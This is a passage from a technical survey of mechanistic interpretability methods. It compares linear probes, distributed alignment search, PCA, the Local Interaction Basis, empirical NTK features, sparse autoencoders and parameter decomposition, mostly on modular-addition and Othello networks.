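In modular addition, a label can become decodable long before the network uses it. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using an optimiser with fixed-length steps. At intervals, they fitted a ridge probe for the residue to the hidden activations on the training pairs only. The probe reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's output did.

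### A probe compared with the readout weights

In the p = 113 transformer, the readout directions uₖ and vₖ come from the output weights and require no labels for a + b. They can be compared directly with a scalar probe for cos(w(a + b)), which is fitted to those labels without using the output weights. The values along uₖ already follow this cosine closely, and a least-squares probe fitted on all pairs predicts it at least as well, so the probe's outputs must be similar to the values along uₖ.

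The directions themselves could still be far apart. In the cluster of 44 neurons at k = 14, each neuron is close to a sum of the same nine terms. If the match were exact, the 44 activations would vary in at most nine dimensions, and an analyst could change the probe's weights along at least 35 dimensions without changing any prediction. The match is only approximate, so small leftover variations determine the probe's weights in those dimensions.

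To see how much this can matter, let f = cos(w(a + b)) and g = cos(w(a − b)), the unwanted wave that ReLU produces along with f. Suppose that a layer has two neurons,

h₁ = f + 0.2g

h₂ = 0.02g

and that the network's output is h₁. The readout direction is (1, 0), and h₁ accounts for 96% of the variance of f. A least-squares probe does better, because f = h₁ − 10h₂ exactly. But its direction, (1, −10), is 84 degrees away from the readout direction. If the analyst patches along it from another input, h₁ moves by only 1/101 of the difference in f, and the output hardly changes. The probe puts most of its weight on a neuron that contains no f at all, because that neuron helps to cancel a small error. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, point out that brain-imaging researchers described the same problem in 2014, although they could not test their decoders by intervening.

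### The labels carry the basis

A residue probe makes no mention of waves, so one might expect it to be neutral between a network that uses a few frequencies and one that does not. It is neutral, and for that reason it can't tell them apart. For every answer c, the label in column c is

1/p + (2/p) Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), for k = 1, …, (p − 1)/2

The terms add up to 1 at the correct answer, where every cosine is 1, and to 0 at any other answer. Each label is therefore an equal mixture of all the frequencies. Conversely, adding up the labels with weights cos(wc) gives cos(w(a + b)). Apart from the constant, the answer labels and the full set of waves in a + b span the same space, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note. This space has p − 1 dimensions.

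If a residue probe predicts its labels exactly, an analyst can turn it into an exact circular probe for any frequency by taking weighted sums of its columns. For example, a layer could have one neuron for each answer, active only when that answer is correct. None of these neurons would be periodic, but a circular probe would succeed at all 56 frequencies, including k = 14.

Accuracy also can't distinguish a layer that contains only the five key frequencies from a layer with one neuron per answer. In the first layer, the best linear prediction of the labels keeps five of the 56 cosines and explains only 5/56, or 9%, of the labels' variance. The prediction is still highest at the correct answer for every input, for the same reason that the logits are, so the probe scores 100%. It would also score 100% on the second layer. Explained variance would distinguish the two layers, and so would fitting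 a circular probe at every frequency and comparing the results.

The names of the numbers are partly arbitrary, because multiplying every number by the same non-zero k keeps every correct sum modulo p correct, although it changes each wave's frequency. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained transformers on addition modulo 113 in two artificial "languages" with separate tokens for the numbers. The two languages' answers occupied almost the same eight-dimensional subspace, with an overlap of 0.944 on a scale where 1 means identical and random subspaces score about 0.21. But the same number corresponded to different directions in that subspace, so a linear classifier trained to detect a sum of zero in one language had only chance accuracy (50%) in the other. When the networks also had to learn the larger of a and b, which fixes the order of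 the numbers, the classifier's accuracy in the other language rose to 76%.

### Othello: black and white, or mine and theirs

The best-known case in which the choice of labels hid a linear representation comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of moves with legal moves. Its input never included the board, but when it was trained on random legal games, only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. For each square, they fitted a probe that classified it as black, white or empty from the 512 values of the model's internal state. Linear probes never got below 20% error, which was not far below their error of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden ReLU layer reached 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the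 model represented the board nonlinearly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most 75% for black and white on the same model. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) used the same labels, and its linear probe worked even on a one-layer model.

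Linear probes fail on colour labels because a disc's colour depends on the product of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a disc of the player to move, −1 for an opponent's disc and 0 for an empty square, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is tm. Because t changes sign at every move, a direction that encodes m is almost uncorrelated with colour on average over a game. A linear probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up 53% of the cases. If it does no better than chance on the colour of the remaining 47%, its accuracy should be about 53 + 23.5 = 76.5%, close to the measured 75%. The nonlinear probe succeeded because it could compute the product tm.

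Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also tested whether the model uses these directions. To flip a disc, they added the "mine" direction for its square to the residual stream at every layer. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board in 1,000 positions. The model averaged 2.72 wrong moves without the intervention and 0.10 with it, about the same as the 0.12 from Li's more complicated method, which used gradient descent through the nonlinear probe. Some attention heads also attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which supports the new labels without relying on a probe. But the board directions don't explain everything the model does, because late in the game it often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board.

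### Distributed alignment search

In the Othello work, researchers fitted a probe first and intervened afterwards. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses the result of the intervention to choose the direction. The analyst states a hypothesis as a small causal model, such as "compute s = a + b mod p, then output s", and picks a layer that might represent s. DAS then learns a rotation of that layer's activation space and assigns some of the rotated axes to s.

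Each training step uses two inputs. With p = 7, the base input might be 5 + 4 and the source input 6 + 1. DAS runs the network on both, replaces the base activation's coordinates on the assigned axes with the source's, rotates back, and lets the network finish. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 2 to 0, the source's sum. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make that answer more likely and leaves the network's own weights alone. If the assigned axes are the columns of P, the new activation is

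h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The usual score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of input pairs for which the network's output matches the causal model's.

Rotating the axes within the chosen subspace leaves PPᵀ unchanged. DAS can therefore identify a subspace for s but cannot separate five frequencies inside it unless the causal model has a variable for each. The hypothesized causal model supplies the basis here, as labels do for a probe.

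The original experiments found perfect alignments for two binary variables: whether two items were equal, and whether one word implied another. But the subspace for implication split further into representations of the individual words, so a perfect score did not mean that the variable was a basic unit. In the original method, the analyst also had to choose the number of axes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns that number together with the rotation.

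### Effects through dormant pathways

Optimising a direction for its effect on the output can produce one that the network doesn't normally use. In the three-neuron network, (1, 1, 0)/√2 is such a direction, because it works only by activating the dormant h₂. Makelov and colleagues looked for directions like this in GPT-2 small. If a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and stops after "John gave milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little.

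Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this position in the MLP's activations and another in the residual stream. They measured how far a patch reduced the correct name's lead in the logits, where 100% means that the lead is gone. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased the lead (−8%), but patching only the DAS direction within it reduced the lead by 46.7%. The layer's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 stream coordinates, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect on later computation. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%. In a similar test, the effect of the residual-stream direction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

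*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that Wu and colleagues dispute this interpretation. In an alternative description, which Makelov and colleagues accept as mathematically equivalent, two subspaces of the layer both carry the name's position, and their effects normally cancel. The patch changes only one of them, which exposes its effect. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. Under either description, the result for the whole layer shows that the MLP as a unit does not pass the position on to the output.

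Tanyel and Ayvaz give a more general reason for comparing a direction with the whole layer. If the activation changes by Δ and w is the gradient of the output, the output changes by about w·Δ. Patching only along a unit vector d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). This is largest when d points halfway between w and Δ, where it equals

½(‖w‖‖Δ‖ + w·Δ)

which is never less than the effect of patching everything. In the three-neuron network, Δ = (1, 0, 1) for each unit of x and w = (0, 2, 1). Patching the whole layer, or h₃ alone, changes the output by 1, while the best single direction changes it by 2.08. A search that rewards larger effects would therefore pass over h₃, the neuron that carries the signal.

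Real models behave similarly. On a sentiment task, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with cross-entropy to find one direction in the last internal state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Patching that direction moved the answer 3.0 times as far as patching the entire state, and the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 across six small models. When they trained DAS to match the whole state's effect instead of exceeding it, most of the excess disappeared, a result they repeated across fourteen models. Because the training objective can produce an excess, a larger effect isn't better evidence for a direction. An excess doesn't discredit a direction either, since the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also exceeded the whole stream's 123.6%.

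### Alignment maps without limits

DAS learns a rotation, but the theory of causal abstraction behind it allows any invertible map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any network aligns with any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. The proof relies on assumptions they argue are reasonable, including that different inputs give different activations.

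The map can itself compute the variable that an analyst is looking for in the network. Suppose the map acts on the input to a modular-addition network, where a and b are still separate, and sends each pair (a, b) to (a + b mod p, a). This map is invertible. Replacing the first coordinate with another input's sum, s′, and mapping back gives the pair (a, s′ − a mod p), so any network that adds correctly will output s′. The interchange accuracy is perfect, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the network has computed the sum before its first layer.

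Sutter and colleagues also tested this on networks that cannot do the task. With nonlinear maps, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on the Mary and John task in Pythia language models with random weights. They also found alignments for the smallest trained Pythia models, which fail at the task.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, but allowing only these assumes that the network represents the variable linearly, which is often part of what the analyst wants to find out. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. But they found that as training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect alignment, so comparing a trained network with an untrained one, using the same kind of map, still gives some information. The Othello probes passed such a comparison. The nonlinear probe could multiply, but this hardly helped it on the untrained network.

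### Regularisation and intervention

Rotations and linear probes leave less room for this kind of invention, but the two-neuron example shows that a linear probe can still fail badly. Emneby and colleagues worked out when to expect this. Along each principal component of the activations (the perpendicular directions in which they vary independently), a ridge probe's weight is

covariance with the label / (variance of the component + λ/n)

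where n is the number of inputs. With λ = 0, a component that barely varies gets a large weight if it has even a small covariance with the label, and random sampling alone supplies some. The penalty keeps the divisor from getting too small. In the two-neuron example, setting λ = 0.01n changes the weights from (1, −10) to about (0.94, −0.19). The probe is then 11 degrees from the readout direction, and a patch along it transfers 96% of the difference in f.

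Emneby and colleagues tested ordinary least squares, ridge regression and DAS on two models. One was a small transformer trained on symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The labels were the probabilities of the three states, because tracking them is the best way to predict the next symbol. The researchers used every sequence of up to eight symbols. The other model was Llama-2-7B, with people's birth years as labels and 8,000 prompts. To test a direction in Llama, they patched the activation along it from one person's prompt into another's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to the source person's. *Intervention loss* is the squared difference between the model's output after an intervention and the output the intervention should have produced.

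| Model | Method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
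| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares probes decoded best but had almost no effect on the output when used to steer. In Llama, intervening with them gave a loss of 13.7, the same as no intervention. Testing on held-out data revealed this problem in Llama, where the least-squares error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge error stayed near 0.28. It did not reveal the problem in the small transformer, where the least-squares probe remained about ten times more accurate than ridge on held-out sequences but still had no effect when used to steer. Ridge did not simply choose the directions with the most variance, since in Llama it largely ignored a component with about 6,700 times the variance of its own direction.

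This is good evidence against unpenalised probes and weaker evidence for ridge probes. Emneby and colleagues chose the λ that gave the lowest intervention loss, so the ridge probes had an advantage on that measure, though not on closeness to DAS. Even the best direction in Llama only halved the loss. The theory covers numerical labels, whereas most probes used in practice are classifiers.

### Decoding from random features

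A linear probe may decode variables accurately even from an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) turned two random numbers into 256 random cosine waves and fed these to a small, untrained ReLU network. With about 100 output features, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly. A linear probe can approximate nearly any smooth function of a network's inputs if the network has enough varied features.

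They propose three further measures. *Reverse predictivity* reverses the regression to measure how much of the features' variance the labels explain. *Spectral concentration* tests whether the features' leading principal components are linear functions of the labels. The third is to fit a probe under one condition and test it under another. At a width of 1,024, the labels explained about 20% of the features' variance in an untrained network, 78% in one trained to report the two numbers, and 99% in one trained on the same task with weight decay. An ordinary probe explained essentially all the variance of the two numbers in all three networks.

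Kutluozen and colleagues also applied the measures to DINOv3, an image model, using drawings of people and animals in two visual styles. A probe for the figures' positions explained 88% of the variance in position, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the model's features, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. When a probe fitted on one style was tested on the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one. Training had therefore added considerable structure, but the positions were far from dominating the representation. On photographs of faces, labels explained 28% to 36% of the maximum variance they could have explained in trained models, and 7% to 11% in untrained ones. On two sets of simpler images, however, probes decoded the labels better from the trained model than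 from the untrained one, even though the trained model had lower reverse predictivity.

Reverse predictivity measures how much of a layer's activity a label accounts for. A network can depend completely on a small part of its activity, so a low score doesn't mean that the network doesn't use the label. In modular addition, for functions of a + b, reverse predictivity over all input pairs equals Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's *Fourier fraction*. They calculate that even a maximum-margin network scores only 0.4, because its squared neurons also produce waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. In their networks for p = 31, the fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

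### Controls for a probe-defined basis

An untrained network with the same architecture is the natural baseline, but the analyst has to tune the probe's penalty separately for it. In the untrained image model, Kutluozen and colleagues' probe explained 33% of the variance of the positions with a fixed penalty and 66% with a penalty chosen by cross-validation.

The analyst should also fit probes to rival labels of similar complexity. To test a claim about frequency 14, the analyst would fit circular probes at all 56 frequencies. To test a claim that a variable is nonlinear, the analyst would try other ways of expressing the variable before adding layers to the probe.

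Held-out data should differ from the training data in a relevant way. If the analyst splits modular addition by pair, the training set may still contain every value of a and of b. Riemenschneider and Frank instead held out all pairs with certain values of a. However, the small transformer of Emneby and colleagues shows that even good performance on new data is not evidence that the model uses the direction the probe finds. The analyst should therefore choose the probe's regularization penalty by trying a range of values and scoring each with interventions on the model. The final test should use a separate set of interventions.

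An intervention also needs baselines, such as the effects of patching the whole layer and of removing an unrelated subspace of the same size. Riemenschneider and Frank estimated an eight-dimensional answer subspace from one language, removed it, and tested the network in the other language. Accuracy fell by 98.9 percentage points. Removing the corresponding subspace of a separately trained network instead lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the damage was specific to directions that this network used.

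Finally, the analyst can check the direction against the weights. In an MLP, the analyst can split the direction into the part that the output matrix passes on and the part that it discards, then repeat the intervention with only the first part. In the p = 113 transformer, the analyst can also compare the probe direction with the readout directions. If a probe for cos(w(a + b)) predicts the same values as uₖ but points in a different direction, patching along each separately will show which one moves the logits.

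## Bases learned without labels

A probe can find only the quantities that an analyst thought to label. Other methods choose directions without labels, by optimising a criterion such as variance or sparsity. They might reveal unexpected structure, but each criterion favours some kinds of structure over others. In a modular-addition network, the structure to recover consists largely of circles, one for each key frequency, so we can compare the methods by what each criterion does to a circle.

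### Principal components

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to it, and so on. Suppose a layer represents each number a as the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p. Along a direction at angle φ, the squared coordinate is

cos²(wa − φ) = ½ + ½ cos(2wa − 2φ)

The last term averages to zero over the p numbers, so the variance is ½ in every direction within the plane of the circle. PCA can find this plane, but any two perpendicular axes within it satisfy PCA's criterion equally well.

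In the two-neuron layer for p = 5, the neurons are the sum and difference of a cosine f and a sine g, and the activations have a variance of 1 in every direction. PCA therefore favors neither the neuron axes nor the axes for f and g. It also doesn't show that g has no effect on the output.

PCA can also mix frequencies. If two circles have the same radius, every direction in the four-dimensional space they share has the same variance. Circles of different sizes are easier to separate, but only if their planes are perpendicular. Suppose two uncorrelated waves have the same variance v and lie along unit directions d₁ and d₂, with cosine ρ between them. The principal components then point along d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂, with variances v(1 + ρ) and v(1 − ρ). For any nonzero ρ, each component is an equal mixture of the two waves. This may be why the largest component of the embedding in Rangamani's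 recurrent network mixed frequencies 47 and 29.

### The Local Interaction Basis

A natural improvement is to take account of what the next layer does with each direction. The *Local Interaction Basis* (LIB), which Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The Local Interaction Basis*, is a practical version of the interaction basis described earlier. It works as follows:

1. In each layer, centre the activations and rotate them onto their principal components. Drop directions with almost no variance, and rescale the others so that each has a variance of 1.
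2. Begin at the last layer, where the principal components serve as the features without any rescaling, and work backwards.
3. In each earlier layer, compute the *Jacobian* J(x) for every input x. This matrix contains the derivative of each feature in the next layer with respect to each direction in the current one.
4. Average JᵀJ over all inputs to get a matrix M, and use its eigenvectors as the new axes. The eigenvalue of an axis measures how strongly the next layer responds to small changes along it.
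5. Drop the axes with eigenvalues near zero, and multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue.

In the p = 5 layer, the activations already have mean zero and a variance of 1 in every direction, so step 1 changes nothing. The output is (h₁ + h₂)/2, which gives J = (½, ½) for every input and

M = ¼ × [1, 1; 1, 1]

The eigenvalue is ½ for the direction (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1). LIB therefore keeps f and drops g, a choice PCA could not make.

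LIB does not remove the ambiguity when the network uses both coordinates of a circle. If the next layer gives each candidate c the score x cos(wc) + y sin(wc), the sum of JᵀJ over the candidates is p/2 times the identity matrix, so every axis in the plane has the same eigenvalue. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expect up to two features per frequency, differing only in phase.

They compared LIB with PCA on five transformers for p = 113, using the architecture of Nanda and colleagues and different random seeds. For each basis, they drew a graph of the features in three layers and used integrated gradients to measure how strongly each feature affected those in the next layer. In the layer between attention and the neurons, they found 14 features in the PCA bases that received information but passed none on, and 3 in the LIB bases. PCA also kept many irrelevant features in the layer just before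 a linear map, but there the analyst could run PCA after the map instead.

LIB did not consistently separate frequencies better than PCA. Bushnaq and colleagues took the top ten features in each layer and counted those for which one Fourier term explained over 90% of the variance. The counts were equal in three networks, slightly higher for PCA in a fourth (16 to 14), and much higher for LIB in the fifth (13 to 5).

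They also removed connections from the graph, weakest first, as long as accuracy stayed above 99.9%. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three. In the simplest network, which the researchers say they cherry-picked, a clustering algorithm mostly separated the main frequencies (49, 38 and 36) into different modules. It separated them less cleanly in the other networks.

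This is modest evidence that the next layer's gradients help exclude unused directions, but almost no evidence that they help identify frequencies. In the language model GPT-2 small, LIB features were no easier to interpret than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect this is because LIB assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which would be false under superposition.

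### Gradients with respect to the weights

An analyst can also take gradients with respect to the weights instead of the activations. For one output f, the *empirical neural tangent kernel* compares two inputs by

K(x₁, x₂) = Σ_μ (∂f(x₁)/∂W_μ)(∂f(x₂)/∂W_μ)

where the sum runs over all the weights. The value is large if small changes to the same weights would move the output in the same way for both inputs. Each eigenvector of K has one entry per input, so it is a function of a and b. Unlike PCA and LIB, this method therefore produces an input-side basis, and it could in principle produce the Fourier basis itself.

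Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested the empirical NTK on two networks for p = 29. One had squared activations, like Gromov's, and used all 14 frequencies. The NTK's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first 56 and again after the next 56, marking off two blocks. The waves in a span 28 dimensions, as do the waves in b, so a block of 56 has exactly enough dimensions for both. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the overlap between the first block and the waves in a was 27.54. The overlap between the second block and the waves in a + b was 26.53, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

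The first block matched the waves even before training, so that match doesn't show that the network had learned anything. The second block matched the waves in a + b only weakly at first, and its match rose fastest near the start of grokking.

Lin's other network was a transformer that used frequencies 1 and 12. The five leading eigenvectors, computed separately for three sets of its weights, almost completely covered the sums of waves such as cos(wa) + cos(wb) at those two frequencies, with overlaps of 3.86 to 3.90 out of 4. This result is more impressive because the method found the two frequencies among 14 without being given them. However, Lin measures the overlap between whole subspaces, so individual eigenvectors could still mix frequencies or phases, as principal components do.

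### The sparse autoencoder objective

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) drops the requirement that there be no more directions than dimensions. It encodes an activation vector x as a list of feature activations z and then reconstructs x from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions. They usually have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions to compensate. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no penalty but keeps only the k largest activations and sets the others to zero.

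PCA has no preference among the axes in a circle's plane. The SAE objective does have a preference, but not for two perpendicular axes.

### Why sparsity tiles a circle

Feature activations can't be negative, so two directions can represent only points in the wedge between them. They can't cover a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin unless the bias shifts the whole circle into that wedge. Four directions, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, can represent every point on the circle without a shift. The penalty at angle θ is then |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 4/π, or about 1.27, over the circle.

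More directions make the penalty smaller. With n evenly spaced directions, the SAE can reconstruct each point exactly from the two nearest ones, at an average penalty of

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

If the SAE can use only one feature at a time, as in a TopK SAE with k = 1, extra directions instead improve the reconstruction. With n directions, the SAE can explain at most ½ + sin(2π/n)/(4π/n) of the variance.

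| Directions around the circle | Average penalty, exact reconstruction | Variance explained with one active feature |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 82% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 95% |
| 16 | 1.01 | 99% |

With 113 directions, one for each number, a single feature reconstructs each point exactly and the penalty is 1. Both versions of the objective therefore reward an SAE for *tiling* the circle, or covering it with features that each respond to a short arc. Rotating all the tiles by the same angle barely changes the score, so two training runs can easily return different features.

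With several frequencies, the solution that the sparsity penalty favors can lack separate features for each circle. Suppose that a layer represents a + b as a point on each of five circles of radius 1. If an SAE tiles each circle with one feature per answer, five features are active at a time and the penalty is 5. It could instead give each answer a single feature that points to its position on all five circles. Only one feature would then be active, and the penalty would be √5, or about 2.24. The SAE would reconstruct the layer perfectly with 113 features, none of which corresponds to a single frequency. These features match the labels of a residue probe, which an analyst might have hoped to avoid by using a method without labels.

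### How SAEs represent curved shapes

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem for curved shapes in general in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They define an SAE as *capturing* a shape if one small, fixed group of features can reconstruct every point on it. For a circle, such a group would reveal the plane but still would not pick out natural axes.

A theorem about an idealised SAE guarantees that it captures a shape in a k-dimensional space under several conditions. The reconstruction must be accurate, k of the feature directions must span the space, and every pair of directions in the dictionary must have a cosine below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. Eight evenly spaced directions around a circle break this condition, because neighbours are 45 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.71. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for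 an SAE that has started to tile the shape with closely spaced directions.

Bhalla and colleagues mixed known shapes in a 128-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 512 features on the result. The outcome depended on how many features could be active at once. With too few, the SAE split each shape into pieces. With about four, a compact group of features captured each shape. With more, many redundant features fired for each point and covered regions of different sizes, which they call *dilution*. Someone analyzing a real network would not know in advance which number to choose.

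SAEs trained on real language models mostly show dilution. Goodfire's plain-language account of its research, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, which represents temperature as a curve. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the curve, and a feature for extreme heat fires at the other. Each label is reasonable, but neither indicates that temperature varies continuously along a curve.

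Tiling also affects interventions. Changing the number that an activation represents requires moving the activation around the circle, but adding more of one feature moves it in a straight line, off the circle. An analyst who steers with a single feature and gets a poor result might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the circle.

Bhalla and colleagues recovered the shapes in their synthetic data by grouping features by which ones tended to fire together and which tended to exclude each other. This worked even when no compact group of features had captured a shape. Grouping features by similar direction alone is unreliable, because features on opposite sides of a circle belong to the same shape but point in opposite directions.

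### Pizza neurons are a hard case

The neurons of a Pizza-type network pose a further difficulty. They act as rectangles in a numerical integral, and the useful result appears only in their weighted sum. Take an ideal group of neurons at one frequency with evenly spread phases φⱼ. If the midpoint of a and b lies at angle t and distance r from the centre, neuron j has the activation

hⱼ = r ReLU(cos(t + φⱼ))

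About half of the group fires on every input, so the neurons are far from sparse. Expanding ReLU in waves gives

ReLU(cos u) ≈ 0.318 + 0.5 cos u + 0.212 cos 2u

The output depends on the cos 2u term, because doubling the midpoint's angle gives w(a + b). Averaged over all inputs, this term accounts for only about 13% of the neurons' variance, while the cos u term accounts for about 74%. The cos u term contains only separate waves in a and b, which the output weights discard. A method that ranks directions by variance, or that is optimized to reconstruct the activations, will therefore concentrate on the cos u term, which does not encode a + b.

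An SAE could still describe this group sparsely. For p = 113, the midpoints lie on at most 226 rays from the centre, two for each answer, so one feature per ray, with activation r, would reconstruct every activation vector exactly. However, these features would only list cases, while the neurons' rule needs only a frequency, a set of phases and two scaling factors. An analyst reading the 226 features one at a time would be unlikely to find that rule.

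The kind of SAE also affects which concepts its features can capture. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary SAE feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. A TopK feature suits concepts that differ in angle, but using a fixed k assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions. In the Pizza disc, each answer occupies a line through the centre, where all the lines meet, so no flat boundary can separate one line from the others. TopK features could separate the lines by angle, but each answer would need two features, one for each half of its line.

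### A crosscoder on modular addition

The most direct test of sparse features on the modular-addition transformer used a *crosscoder*, an SAE that reconstructs several layers from one shared set of features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much of each neuron's input can come from a single feature. For each neuron on each input, the researchers divided the absolute size of the largest feature contribution by the sum of the absolute sizes of all contributions. They then trained crosscoders with a penalty on every contribution except the largest.

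In a small language model trained on children's stories, the average share was 30% without the penalty. The penalty could raise it to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, or to 92% with a 25% increase in reconstruction error. In the modular-addition transformer, the error rose sharply once the share passed 60%.

The researchers' explanation is that each neuron needs at least a sine and a cosine of its frequency, which carry independent information. This fits the geometry of a circle, but it assumes that the crosscoder has sine and cosine features. If the crosscoder instead tiled the circles, with one feature for each value of a and one for each value of b, no neuron would need separate sine and cosine features. A neuron with the input cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) would still receive two contributions, and the larger would average only about two-thirds of their total size. The limit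 of about 60% may therefore come from the need to combine a with b, as well as from the circle. Looking at when each feature fires would help distinguish these explanations.

### Does good reconstruction mean the right features?

When the true features are unknown, analysts often judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this criterion on synthetic data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them with random magnitudes. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features and sparsity. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.8.

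In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three kinds of SAE recovered only 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not reflect this difference.

The two figures are compatible because the features' probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16. The most common 9% of features therefore account for about 59% of all activity. An SAE can find those features, approximate part of the rest with its remaining directions, and still score fairly well.

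Rarity is only part of the explanation. When all features were equally common, the same three kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with one finding only 3 of 3,200. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. This is serious evidence against the methods that failed, but defenders of SAEs can fairly reply that the objective can recover the right features if the sparsity limit is strict enough.

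Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding some parts at or near random values. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on the usual measures:

| Measure | Baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

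One of the baselines is only partly random, because it lets each feature direction move as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. A direction can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The comparison is good evidence that the usual scores aren't enough to validate a set of features, but weaker evidence that the trained SAEs learned nothing.

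Modular addition avoids part of this problem because an analyst can compare the learned features with known sine and cosine waves. The analyst still has to define "true features". For example, an SAE with one feature per answer would fail a test for sines and cosines, although it would describe the sum correctly.

### Splitting the weights instead

*Parameter decomposition* splits the network's weights, rather than its activations, into components. It trains the components of each weight matrix to add up to the original matrix. Only a few components should be necessary for any one input, and each should be simple, for example by having low rank. An analyst could then treat each component as one piece of the network's mechanism. The papers that introduced the method in 2025 tested it on small networks built to study superposition, not on modular arithmetic.

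We can still work out what its low-rank and sparsity criteria favour. W_L, the map from neurons to logits, is close to a sum of ten simple components, two for each key frequency. Low rank doesn't determine their phases, because shifting both waves of a frequency by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. Sparsity does little to determine them either, because the network uses all five frequencies on almost every input.

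In the embedding, sparsity would favour splitting the matrix into its 113 columns rather than into waves. Each column is a rank-1 component, and the network uses only the columns for a and b on any given input, so this split leaves two components active at a time. Splitting by waves leaves at least ten active. Unless the method also penalises the total number of components, it would probably return this lookup table, much as an SAE would tile the circle.

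### What each method has to be told

None of these methods needs labels, but each needs other choices from the analyst.

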